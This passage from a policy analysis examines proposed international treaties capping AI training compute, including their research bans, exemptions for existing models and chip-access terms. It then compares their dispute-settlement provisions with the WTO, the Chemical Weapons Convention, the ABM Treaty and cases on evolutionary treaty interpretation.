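| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues | 4.1 × 10^25 | 6.2 |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 5.9 × 10^28 | 2.1 |

Progress comes in jumps, though all these figures assume it is steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years' worth of progress at the average rate. They worry more about jumps than the average rate because the parties might get little warning of them.

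Training also gets cheaper because the price of computing power falls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a given sum buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. This does not change what 10^24 FLOP can achieve, but after five years a run of that size would cost about a quarter of what it does now. More states and companies could then afford to train at the ceiling, which would narrow the gap between them and the leaders.

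### The ban on research

The report draft would slow this drift by banning some kinds of research. The ban would cover methods that significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI, greatly cut the compute needed to train it, or spread a training run over many small sites. It would also cover better AI chips and better ways of making them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the compute limit effective.

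They are fairly hopeful about enforcement, since perhaps a few thousand or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Inspectors could interview them and check where they work. Barnett sees more difficulties. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may not admit them to a secret research programme either. If AI systems learn to do the research themselves, rules aimed at human researchers will achieve much less.

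A research ban could also preserve differences between developers. A company that has found efficient training methods and kept them secret would still know them after the treaty took effect, while a competitor trying to discover the same methods might be doing prohibited research. The approved list could reduce this advantage if it contained only published techniques, because the company couldn't then use its secret ones in larger runs. The draft leaves the contents of the list to the coalition's technical body.

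### Models from before the treaty

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The report draft lets people keep using them, partly because the developers of many of these models have published the weights and nobody can take them back.

Owners could also keep improving old models, within a compute limit. The draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as "post-training" and prohibits such runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models. (The book draft, published with *If Anyone Builds It*, defines post-training the same way.) The definition leaves unclear whether several runs on the same model count together towards the limit. If they don't, an owner could exceed it in total through a series of permitted runs.

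A company might train a model with 10^26 FLOP shortly before the treaty takes effect, after which no competitor may use more than a hundredth of that compute for a new model. If algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, new models at the ceiling will match the old one after about 4.2 years, and the exemption will have lost most of its value. If the research ban slows progress to a factor of 1.2 a year, matching the old model will take about 25 years. The ban that keeps the ceiling effective would therefore also keep the early leaders ahead. This is the strongest argument that the report draft, with its numbers left unchanged, would entrench existing capabilities.

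The effect of exempting old models depends on who holds them. If a model's weights are published, the exemption helps anyone with the chips to run it. The exemption gives a model's owner a lasting advantage only if the owner has kept the weights private.

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), contains no such exemption. It would ban the possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP as well as their development. The leaders would have to give up their best models, which would shrink the gap at once if they complied, but other states could hardly check that they had. As Barnett points out about dangerous models, weights are easy to copy, and a state that has deleted every copy may have no way to prove it. A ban on possession could therefore favour whichever state was most willing to cheat.

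### Access for states without frontier developers

Most states have no company that trains frontier models, so the terms on which they can buy chips and use other countries' models matter more to them than the ceiling on training.

Under Article XIII of the report draft, which covers models that the coalition's technical body tests, parties gain access to models they did not train only if the owner grants it. Governments today likewise depend on what companies in other countries choose to sell them, but a government, or a company it supports, can also try to build a comparable model. Under the treaty, a state that wanted a model as good as the best exempted one could neither train its own above the ceiling nor claim a right to use the exempted model. This is entrenchment as defined earlier, because the treaty closes one way the state might have caught up.

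The draft is more generous to parties on chips. There is a presumption of approval for AI chip sales within and between parties, and of denial for sales to states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues intend this as a reason to join. A state that cannot buy advanced chips under current American export controls could be better off inside the treaty, and its access would no longer depend on the United States alone.

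The draft is much stricter about chipmaking equipment. Every member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must consent to transfers. Scher and colleagues explain that chips last a few years, whereas a state with its own chip industry could leave the treaty and keep producing them. The research ban also covers advances in chip manufacturing. Today the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for them. If these rules stayed fixed, other countries would find it very hard to build their own chip industry, although they could buy more chips than before.

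Another clause allows the Executive Council to limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and for modest expansion. The effect would depend on who received the new chips. If each state could only replace the chips it had, the leader in the example would stay at 100 units and the follower at 20, whatever the ceiling on training allowed. This would freeze stocks even though the treaty's text doesn't require it.

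Poorer states might ask for a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting these rules. Miotti's draft obliges parties only to "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute the benefits globally. A tribunal could do little to enforce this promise. The NPT contains a similar promise about peaceful nuclear technology, but in the 1970s the main exporting countries set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on common restrictions on their sales without needing the buyers' consent.

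An exact entitlement would be easier to enforce, but it could lose value over time. A right to rent 1,000 H100 chips is worth less each year if other states can expand their computing power. A right to one per cent of the coalition's computing power would keep its value better. Similarly, a right to use certain named models becomes less useful as better ones appear. A right to use the best model on the market avoids this problem but leaves more room for disputes about what "best" means.

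Even a modest entitlement has some value if it is hard to change. A country without its own developers has little to bargain with later, and a fixed text would stop suppliers from cutting it off when relations soured. Switzerland similarly benefited from a fixed text when France wanted to move the customs line around Geneva. A country without its own developers might still reasonably object to a treaty that guaranteed it access as a customer but prevented it from ever becoming a producer.

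### If the limit loses its grip

As developers learn to train more capable models with 10^24 FLOP, the treaty could also end up controlling little. Barnett distinguishes two problems. Developers in monitored data centres could train dangerous models below the limit, and the parties could respond by lowering it. Other people could train such models on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor, and a lower limit would not help against them. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train one, Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible.

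Leaders would lose the protection that a working treaty might have given their position. It is less clear who would gain. Small companies, poorer states and criminals would be able to get capable AI. But states with secret research programmes or hidden chips would also be well placed, and these are likely to include some of the largest powers. Barnett expects that governments which see a prohibition coming might stockpile chips, and that some will not let anyone count the chips in their military data centres.

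Under a fixed-rule treaty, a few reluctant parties could block a lower limit or the monitoring of smaller clusters. The report draft allows its numbers to be revised, but a single member of the Executive Council could veto a reduction and keep the old limit in force. Since the same limit permits more capable models each year, a state that wanted more freedom to develop AI could get it just by refusing every reduction. Both leading and trailing states could do this, and a trailing state still working its way up to the limit might have the stronger reason to refuse.

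## Standing dispute settlement and the record of the World Trade Organization

Governments will sometimes accuse one another of exceeding a limit on AI training, and a treaty needs a way to settle these disputes. Settlement systems differ mainly in who may bring a case, who decides it, whether the decision binds the loser, and what happens after a breach.

The table compares three other systems with the two AI drafts. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, which share rules on tariffs, subsidies and other barriers to trade. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, leaves enforcement to a council and a conference of governments. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, and the two governments discussed complaints in a joint committee, the Standing Consultative Commission.

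| System | Who may bring a case | Who decides | Does the decision bind? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Any member government | A panel of three independent experts, then (until 2019) an Appellate Body | Yes, unless the loser appeals to the Appellate Body, which now has no members | The loser must change its policy. If it refuses, the winner may raise trade barriers of equal value |
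| CWC | Any party | A council of 41 governments or the conference of all parties. The International Court of Justice, if both sides agree | The conference can suspend a party's rights, but can only recommend collective measures | Loss of rights, collective measures such as sanctions, referral to the United Nations |
| ABM commission | The United States or the Soviet Union | Both governments together | Only if both agree | Nothing specified, though the other side could leave the treaty |
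| Report draft | Any party | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China, by consensus | The Council can order some measures, but an accused member may be able to block them | More monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, "Protective Actions" |
| Book draft | Any party | An Executive Council of 15 governments, by majority | The Council can order some measures | The same as in the report draft |

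The ABM commission is the nearest precedent for a council of the United States and China. It met in private and could act only if both governments agreed. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, and this one stood far inland. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking spacecraft, and the commission had no power to rule on that claim. The dispute ended in 1989, after relations had improved, when the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar and its foreign minister admitted the violation.

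Under the CWC, governments can act by majority. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the council, after investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Russia voted against the suspension and could have blocked it if the conference had required consensus.

### Article XI of the report draft, step by step

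Suppose Canada suspects that an American company has carried out a training run above the ceiling. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, Canada notifies the United States and shares its concern with the Executive Council and the head of the technical body. The United States must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The CWC allows ten days for a reply, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow for AI.

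If the answer does not satisfy Canada, it can ask the Council to "assist in adjudicating and clarifying the concern". The Council must then provide any relevant information it has. It may also ask the technical body to compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend ways to resolve the dispute.

Canada may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council must approve the request by consensus. The United States then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, but both countries must approve the team's members.

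Finally, the Council decides whether a violation occurred. If it finds one, it can require extra monitoring or the surrender of AI hardware, and it can call for sanctions. It can also recommend Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

Scher and colleagues hope this timetable is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. However, Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling, so a Council that could not agree might leave Canada's complaint open indefinitely.

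### When a member of the Council is the accused

Article III of the draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Council. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term probably covers a finding that leads to sanctions. Neither Article III nor Article XI requires an accused member to abstain. The United States and China may therefore each be able to block findings against themselves or their allies. Canada has no veto, so it would escape a finding only if the United States or China blocked it.

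This is political settlement, not an independent tribunal. The Council does adjudicate, but its members are governments with interests in the result.

Making the accused party abstain would not fix the problem in a council of two. If the United States stepped aside, China would decide the case alone, and the United States would hardly accept its main rival as its only judge. The Council would need more members, or the parties would have to refer such cases to outside arbitrators.

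The same problem affects decisions about individual training runs. Inspectors from the United States and China must each approve any run above 10^22 FLOP. If the American inspectors rejected a Canadian developer's run, the developer could ask its government to complain under Article XI, but the United States might then block the complaint in the Council.

When the Council cannot agree, the draft still lets parties act on their own. Article XII allows any party with "credible evidence" of an attempt to build superintelligence to take Protective Actions as a last resort, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The need for consensus might prevent the Council from condemning a strike by one of its own members. In a serious dispute, then, the United States and China restrain each other mostly through their ability to retaliate, while a country without cyber forces or long-range weapons can do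 little more than protest.

The CWC, from which Scher and colleagues took much of Article XI, protects the accuser better. Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. No party has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well the rule would work against a major power. The CWC also lets the two sides take a dispute to the International Court of Justice if both agree, an option Article XI leaves out.

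The draft published with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has the same steps and deadlines in its Article XI. Governments would still judge disputes, but by majority vote in a council of 15, so eight of them could find against the United States if all members took part.

### What other AI proposals provide

Dispute settlement has received little attention in other proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent plans for international agreements and identifies five processes that such agreements need: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives to join. Settling disputes is not among them. The paper proposes that an international network of government AI safety institutes oversee audits, and the network could pause the development of a model if the risks were unacceptable. Each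 pause would be a decision about a single model, and a government that thought the decision wrong or biased would want somewhere to appeal.

Under the Council of Europe's convention on AI, parties must seek to settle disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, including their own conference. A party that prefers not to settle can't be forced to. This may suit a convention of general principles, but under a treaty limiting AI training, a government would want a dispute resolved before its rival finished the next model.

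### A court the loser could not block

International trade has a stronger system. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which governed world trade from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995, panels of experts heard disputes. A panel's report took effect only if all parties accepted it, so the loser could block it, much as a Council member might under the AI report draft. Losing governments still let most reports through, because they wanted the system to work when they brought complaints themselves. Blocking became more common in the 1980s, and the United States in particular pressed for a firmer system.

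The WTO's founders reversed the rule. A panel report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Similarly, the accused government can block only the first request to set up a panel. In February 2026, for example, members set up a panel on Indian incentives for batteries and electric vehicles at China's second request (LexisNexis, *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal*, 2026). On 24 November the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026), but Brazil can get the panel by asking again.

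After the panel ruled, either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each case. If the loser then failed to comply, the winner could ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs worth about as much as the trade it was losing.

Governments used this system heavily. They had brought 488 disputes by the end of 2014 and resolved about half of them in talks, according to a WTO brochure. Brazil's complaint about the new duties is dispute number 646. The head of the WTO's legal division said in the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) that the United States has filed 124 complaints and the European Union 114. Together they account for more than a third of the total.

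Even at its best, the WTO was too slow for disputes about AI. The brochure gives about 14 months for a panel and three for an appeal. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of nearly five over those 17 months. Under WTO rulings, the loser must also change its policy but need not compensate the winner for past losses. That can end an unlawful tariff, but an illegally trained model would still exist after the ruling.

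### Members who cannot change the rules

The WTO's members make rules by consensus, meaning a decision passes if no member present formally objects. The founding agreement allows votes on many matters, but members almost never hold them. At the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, 129 members wanted to add an agreement on easing foreign investment to the WTO's treaties. Türkiye dropped its objection, but India, the only remaining opponent, blocked the addition, according to *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, from the Canadian research institute IISD.

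Members have one way to correct the judges without unanimity. Three quarters of them can adopt an "authoritative interpretation", which settles what a provision means for everyone, though they may not use it to amend the text. With 166 members, this takes 125 votes. Members have never formally used this power. Governments that expect to lose some votes have a reason to protect consensus even when it blocks a decision they want, and a large member that was outvoted might ignore the result.

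Governments left larger changes to the Doha Round, negotiations that began in Qatar in November 2001 and were due to end by January 2005. Ministers wanted to cut farm subsidies and tariffs, open markets in services and give poorer countries better terms. They treated the round as a single package, so no part would be final until governments had agreed on everything. Talks broke down in July 2008, largely because the United States and India disagreed over how freely poorer countries could raise tariffs when food imports surged. By 2015 ministers could no longer agree on whether to continue the round.

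Members have still concluded agreements on customs procedures in 2013 and on fishing subsidies in 2022, and in 2015 they promised to end farm export subsidies. But most of the rules that panels apply today date from 1994, before online trade mattered much and before China joined in 2001.

### Complaints of judicial overreach

Negotiators produced few new rules, so judges developed much of trade law. The WTO's founding texts forbid panels and the Appellate Body from adding to or reducing members' rights and obligations. The United States says they did so regularly, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

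One of the WTO's most bitter disputes was over how to calculate anti-dumping duties, which governments may charge on goods that foreign firms sell more cheaply abroad than at home. If a firm makes two sales abroad, one at $10 below its home price and one at $10 above, the average difference is zero. American officials counted the difference on the higher-priced sale as zero, which gave an average of $5 below the home price and justified a duty. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement doesn't mention this method, called "zeroing", and American negotiators thought they had kept the right to use it. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it.

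American officials also object that the judges treated past rulings as binding precedent, missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, and stayed on cases after their terms had expired. The Korean journalist 도 lists these complaints in *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어* but suspects the real reason is that the rulings limited what the United States could do to protect its own industries. Both explanations fit the dispute over zeroing, in which the United States lost a policy it valued through a ruling it thought had no basis in the text.

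Defenders of the Appellate Body reply that negotiators left many provisions vague because they could not agree, and that judges must still rule on them. The Appellate Body also interpreted some old words according to their present-day meaning.

In most countries a legislature that dislikes a ruling can pass a new law. The United States tried to restore zeroing in the Doha talks and failed, and an authoritative interpretation would have needed support from many of the governments that opposed the practice. But the United States could block the appointment of judges, because appointments require consensus and the rules don't provide for a vote when consensus fails.

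The United States used this power against an individual judge in 2016, when the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea, citing his rulings. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and the Biden administration continued the policy. *Busier than ever*, a 2018 forecast of the WTO's caseload, correctly warned that the system would stop working in December 2019, when only one judge would remain. The last judge's term ended in November 2020, and all seven seats have been empty since.

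If states cannot correct a tribunal's rulings by changing the rules, they may stop appointing judges to it. The drafters of an AI treaty could reduce this risk by letting judges serve until their successors are appointed, or by letting someone outside the dispute appoint new ones after a deadline. A large state that lost an important case could still refuse to comply.

### Appeals into the void

A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body that has no judges. The panel's report cannot take effect while the appeal is pending, so the case stops there. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". The Mail & Guardian reports that the WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, and four in the past year.

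The United States has itself appealed panel rulings to the empty Appellate Body. In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods, imposed under a law known as Section 301, broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs. In early 2026 it also appealed a panel report on its clean energy tax credits.

Smaller economies can do the same. Indonesia banned nickel ore exports so that companies would process the metal inside the country. The European Union complained, and a panel ruled against the ban in 2022. The EU had repeatedly offered Indonesia another way to hear an appeal, according to *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026), issued by its diplomatic service, the EEAS. Indonesia appealed into the void instead. An effective tribunal would have made it harder for Indonesia to build up a processing industry this way,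 so the tribunal's weakness protected a developing country's industrial policy, just as it had protected a large power's tariffs in another dispute.

The EU's alternative is the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, which began in 2020. Its members promise in advance to send appeals in their disputes with each other to arbitrators, under an existing arbitration clause in the WTO's rules. By March 2026 it had 61 members, including China, the EU and Japan, and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) puts its members' share of world trade at roughly 60 per cent. The WTO's director-general argues that the arrangement is more valuable than two appeals suggest, because members have also promised each other not to block rulings by appealing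 to an Appellate Body that cannot hear cases.

The United States and India remain outside the arrangement. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* explains that India objects because an arrangement for willing members weakens the principle of consensus and, if it works well, will reduce pressure on the United States to restore the Appellate Body. But without the arrangement, its members would have had no reliable appeals, and that pressure has not restored the Appellate Body in seven years.

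Governments still file cases, though fewer than before. The WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2019) reports 38 in 2018, and MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* reports 10 in 2024 and 13 in 2025. The average from 1995 to 2014 was about 24 a year. Some of the fall probably has other causes, but a complaint is less useful when the losing side can block the ruling by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no members. Even so, five panel reports took effect without an appeal in the two years to March 2026, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves.

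### After the 2026 ministerial conference

The WTO's *Dispute settlement* reports that in 2022 ministers promised talks aimed at a fully working dispute system by 2024. They missed that date, and the conference in Yaoundé did not repair the system. Ministers agreed informally on a direction for wider reform, including the question of whether consensus should work differently for different kinds of decisions. But they had tied its formal adoption to a deal on digital trade, and that deal failed.

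The disagreement was over a promise, first made in 1998, not to charge customs duties on downloads and other electronic transmissions. The United States wanted to make it permanent, while several developing countries wanted to keep the option of taxing this trade. Members did not agree to renew the promise, so it lapsed at the end of March. A veto can therefore end an existing rule as well as block a new one, because a temporary rule expires if members cannot agree to extend it.

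Ministers sent the unfinished decisions back to the WTO's General Council in Geneva, where all members sit. The council met for two days in October but made no concrete decisions on reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. That month, Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the talks as full of ideas but unlikely to reach agreement.

On 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start choosing new appellate judges. The United States refused again and said it could not accept a fully working Appellate Body while reform talks continued. The 132 members exceed the 125 needed for an authoritative interpretation, but choosing judges requires consensus. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would remove the appeals that losing governments now use to stop a case.

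### Where security limits a tribunal

Even a fully staffed court may have little power to review national security measures. Article XXI of the GATT, now part of WTO law, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long argued that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. If so, a state could excuse almost any breach by calling it a security measure.

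A panel first ruled on the WTO's national security exception in 2019, after Ukraine complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia by road and rail. The panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, but that the government could judge what was necessary as long as it acted in good faith. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was clearly an emergency. In December 2022, other panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States said it would not let the WTO review its security decisions and appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case, so the rulings did not become binding.

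In the same month, China filed a WTO complaint about American export controls on advanced chips. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. A tribunal under an AI treaty would often hear this argument, because governments regard chips, data centres and model weights as security matters.

Negotiators could leave out a security exception, as the CWC does for its ban on chemical weapons, or include one and let judges review how governments use it. Some governments might then refuse to join. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit on their own procedure when they write that no agreement can stop a party from taking protective actions it considers necessary for its security.

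### Did the WTO's rules entrench old advantages?

The WTO's limits on farm subsidies favoured countries that had already spent heavily on them. Its agriculture agreement limited the kinds of subsidy that distort trade most, and based each country's limit on what it had spent in 1986–88. Rich countries had to cut that amount by 20 per cent. The United States had spent nearly $24 billion a year and kept the right to spend $19.1 billion. Most developing countries had spent little, so they received no such allowance and may subsidise only up to 10 per cent of the value of their production. China accepted a limit of 8.5 per cent when it joined. In 2017 China and India complained that developed countries held more than 90 per cent of the large allowances, worth nearly $160 billion.

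The dispute system enforced this division. In 2019 a panel upheld an American complaint that China had exceeded its 8.5 per cent limit for wheat and rice. China could not defend itself by pointing to the larger American allowance, because both countries had agreed to the figures. The case closely fits the claim about tribunals and fixed rules. The limits reflected past spending, the Doha talks failed to change them, and the panel applied them to a country that had since become rich enough to spend more.

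The agreement did not favour the old subsidisers in every respect. The American allowance is a fixed number of dollars and has lost nearly half its value to inflation since 2000, whereas China's is a percentage, so it grows with Chinese farm output. Members also eased one limit without changing the text. In 2013 they agreed, mainly because India insisted, not to bring certain cases against developing countries' existing food-stock programmes.

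In 2002 Brazil challenged American cotton subsidies before the same tribunal. The United States replied that its farm support stayed within the agreed limits. Brazil argued that the payments broke a separate agreement on subsidies because they encouraged American farmers to grow too much cotton, which pushed down the world price. Brazil won in 2004 and on appeal in 2005. The United States ended one of the programmes in 2006 but left much of its support in place.

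In 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate, and Brazil prepared measures worth about $830 million a year, including some against American patents and copyrights. The United States then agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it ended the dispute with a final payment of $300 million. Brazil thus obtained payments from a much richer country under rules that neither could change alone.

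The cases differ in the type of rule involved. China faced a limit that assigned each country its own share. Brazil relied on a general prohibition on causing a certain kind of harm, which applied to all countries, including the United States. An AI treaty that gave each state a quota based on its past computing power would resemble the limits on farm subsidies. A duty not to endanger other parties through AI development would be more like the rule Brazil used, and would give weaker states a claim they could argue in court.

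Fixed rules did not stop power from shifting. China's share of world goods exports rose from about 4 per cent in 2001 to more than 14 per cent two decades later. The WTO's rules did not cause all of that growth, but they gave China steadier access to foreign markets. The United States, which had led the effort to create a strong court in the 1990s, later disabled it.

Brazil's victory also depended on its size. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali grow cotton too, and American subsidies lowered the price their farmers received. In 2003 they asked WTO members to phase the subsidies out and to compensate them in the meantime. They lacked Brazil's legal resources and traded too little with the United States for retaliation to put pressure on it, so they took their demand to the Doha talks and never received the compensation.

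## How fixed wording changes through interpretation

Even a fixed-rule treaty can come to require something new without an amendment, because somebody has to decide what its words mean, often for ships, weapons or computers that the negotiators never saw. The Executive Council would do this under the AI report draft, and judges would do it under a treaty with a standing tribunal. Either could widen or narrow the treaty's limits, and how far they could go depends on the kind of wording the negotiators chose.

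### The Vienna rules as a procedure

The common rules for reading treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). They also apply as custom, and so bind states that never joined the Convention, including the United States. To interpret a disputed term, a judge or official uses the following materials:

1. The text. Words have their ordinary meaning, unless the parties intended a special one, for instance by defining a term.
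2. The context, which includes the rest of the treaty, its preamble and annexes, and any agreement that all the parties made when they concluded it.
3. The treaty's object and purpose.
4. Later developments. These are agreements between the parties about what the treaty means, practice that establishes such an agreement, and other rules of international law that apply between them.
5. The drafting history, such as negotiating records. An interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning. It can determine the meaning only if the other materials leave the term obscure or lead to a result that is "manifestly absurd or unreasonable".

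The first four have no fixed ranking. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, calls interpretation "a single combined operation" in its 2018 conclusions, reproduced in the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). In practice, interpreters start with the treaty's words and can't use its purpose to replace them.

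If a treaty has official texts in several languages, they normally have equal authority, and whoever interprets the treaty must resolve any difference by looking for the meaning that best reconciles them. A treaty between the United States and China would probably have English and Chinese texts, so a dispute about the meaning of "training" might also involve the Chinese word for it.

### Tourists on the San Juan River

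In 1858 Nicaragua and Costa Rica placed part of their border along the Costa Rican bank of the San Juan River. This gave Nicaragua the water, but Costa Rica received a perpetual right to sail on it "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua restricted Costa Rican boats during an armed conflict in the 1980s and charged fees for their passengers in the 1990s, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 13 July 2009* (2009). Costa Rica took the dispute to the Court in 2005.

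In the International Court of Justice's *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009), the judges first had to translate the Spanish phrase *con objetos de comercio*. Nicaragua proposed "with articles of trade", which would cover only boats that carried goods. Costa Rica proposed "for the purposes of commerce". The sentence continued "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", and the judges pointed out that one can have commerce with Nicaragua but hardly articles with Nicaragua. An 1857 peace treaty, which never entered into force, had used a different word for goods, *artículos*. In 1887, both governments had also sent English translations to US President Grover Cleveland for an arbitration, and both translations said "for the purposes of commerce".

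Nicaragua replied that "commerce" in 1858 meant buying and selling goods. It admitted that boats were already carrying passengers at a good profit then, but said people did not call this commerce. Costa Rica wanted the word to cover almost any dealings between people, including trips by villagers and public officials.

The judges accepted neither meaning. Costa Rica's was so broad that the phrase would have excluded almost no boats on the river. Against Nicaragua, they held that when parties use a generic term in a treaty made for a very long or unlimited time, a court should generally presume that the term's meaning evolves. "Commerce" is generic because it refers to a whole class of activity, and the treaty had no end date. The judges therefore used the word's present meaning, an approach called evolutionary interpretation. Carrying passengers for a real price is commerce today, so Costa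 Rican boats may carry paying tourists.

The right to sail for commerce still did not cover police boats or free trips. But the judges found a separate, narrow right for people on the Costa Rican bank to use the river for needs such as school and medical care. No clause granted this right; the judges inferred it from the position of the border, since the negotiators could hardly have meant to cut villagers off from their usual route. Nicaragua also gained from the passage of time, because it may regulate the boats to protect the environment, an aim the court thought nobody could have anticipated in 1858.

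Courts do not give every old treaty term its current meaning. In 1952 the same court gave "dispute" in an 1836 treaty with Morocco the meaning it had in 1836. Bjorge (2011) points out in *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* that lawyers had associated evolutionary interpretation mainly with human rights treaties before the San Juan case.

### Sea turtles as exhaustible resources

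World trade law provides a prominent example. Sea turtles drown in shrimp nets, and in the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles as American law required. This usually meant making trawlers fit a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO. The United States relied on a 1947 GATT clause that excuses measures "relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources". The complaining governments argued that the negotiators had meant finite resources such as minerals, not animals, which reproduce.

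In its 1998 report on the case, known as US–Shrimp, the Appellate Body answered that a species can die out and is therefore exhaustible. It read the clause in light of the environmental concerns of the 1990s and described "natural resources" as "by definition, evolutionary". Newer texts supported this reading. The 1994 agreement that created the WTO mentions sustainable development in its preamble, and a convention on trade in endangered species lists all seven species of sea turtle.

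The United States still lost in 1998, because it had applied the ban unfairly, giving countries around the Caribbean three years to adapt and the Asian exporters about four months. It then changed how it applied the ban, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the revised policy over Malaysia's objection. The evolving meaning had helped a large importer against poorer exporters. Reading old words by their present meaning favours whichever state, weak or strong, has an interest that the words now cover.

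### When the objector has not agreed

Parties can also settle a treaty's meaning among themselves, through a later agreement or through how they apply the treaty. Under the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), a later agreement on meaning requires a common understanding that the parties know of and accept, though it need not be legally binding. Practice carries more weight if it is clear, specific and repeated. A state's silence can count as acceptance if the situation called for a reaction, so a government that dislikes a new reading is wise to protest early.

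Only the conduct of states qualifies as practice in this sense. Even if every AI company counted its training compute in the same convenient way, this would not establish what the parties had agreed, but if governments received reports based on that method for years and none objected, their silence might.

A decision by a conference of the parties counts as an agreement on a treaty's meaning only if it expresses agreement in substance, whatever the voting procedure. The International Court of Justice applied a similar limit in Whaling in the Antarctic (2014). The 1946 whaling convention lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and Japan continued to use this clause after a ban on commercial whaling took effect in the 1980s. Australia sued, arguing that a government may permit killing only if no other research method is available. It relied partly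 on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission, in which the convention's members meet.

The judges noted that many of these resolutions had passed without the support of some members, notably Japan, so they could not be an agreement between the parties about what the clause meant. Members had adopted other resolutions by consensus, but these only asked governments to consider whether methods that do not kill whales would work.

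Japan still lost the case, by twelve votes to four. The judges examined its research programme, which had killed about 3,600 minke whales, and found that the programme's design was not reasonable for achieving its stated scientific aims. They also found little sign that Japan had studied the alternatives, as recommended in the consensus resolutions. The majority of members could not change the clause over Japan's objection, but the judges could still apply its original wording strictly.

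The WTO's authoritative interpretations can bind members who vote against them only because every member accepted that rule in the founding agreement. Under an AI treaty without such a rule, any party could block an agreement on the treaty's meaning by voting against it.

### Lasers and the ABM Treaty

In 1985 the American government tried to reinterpret the ABM Treaty for a technology that barely existed when the two sides signed it in 1972. Article V banned developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, announced in 1983, included research on lasers and particle beams that might one day destroy missiles from space.

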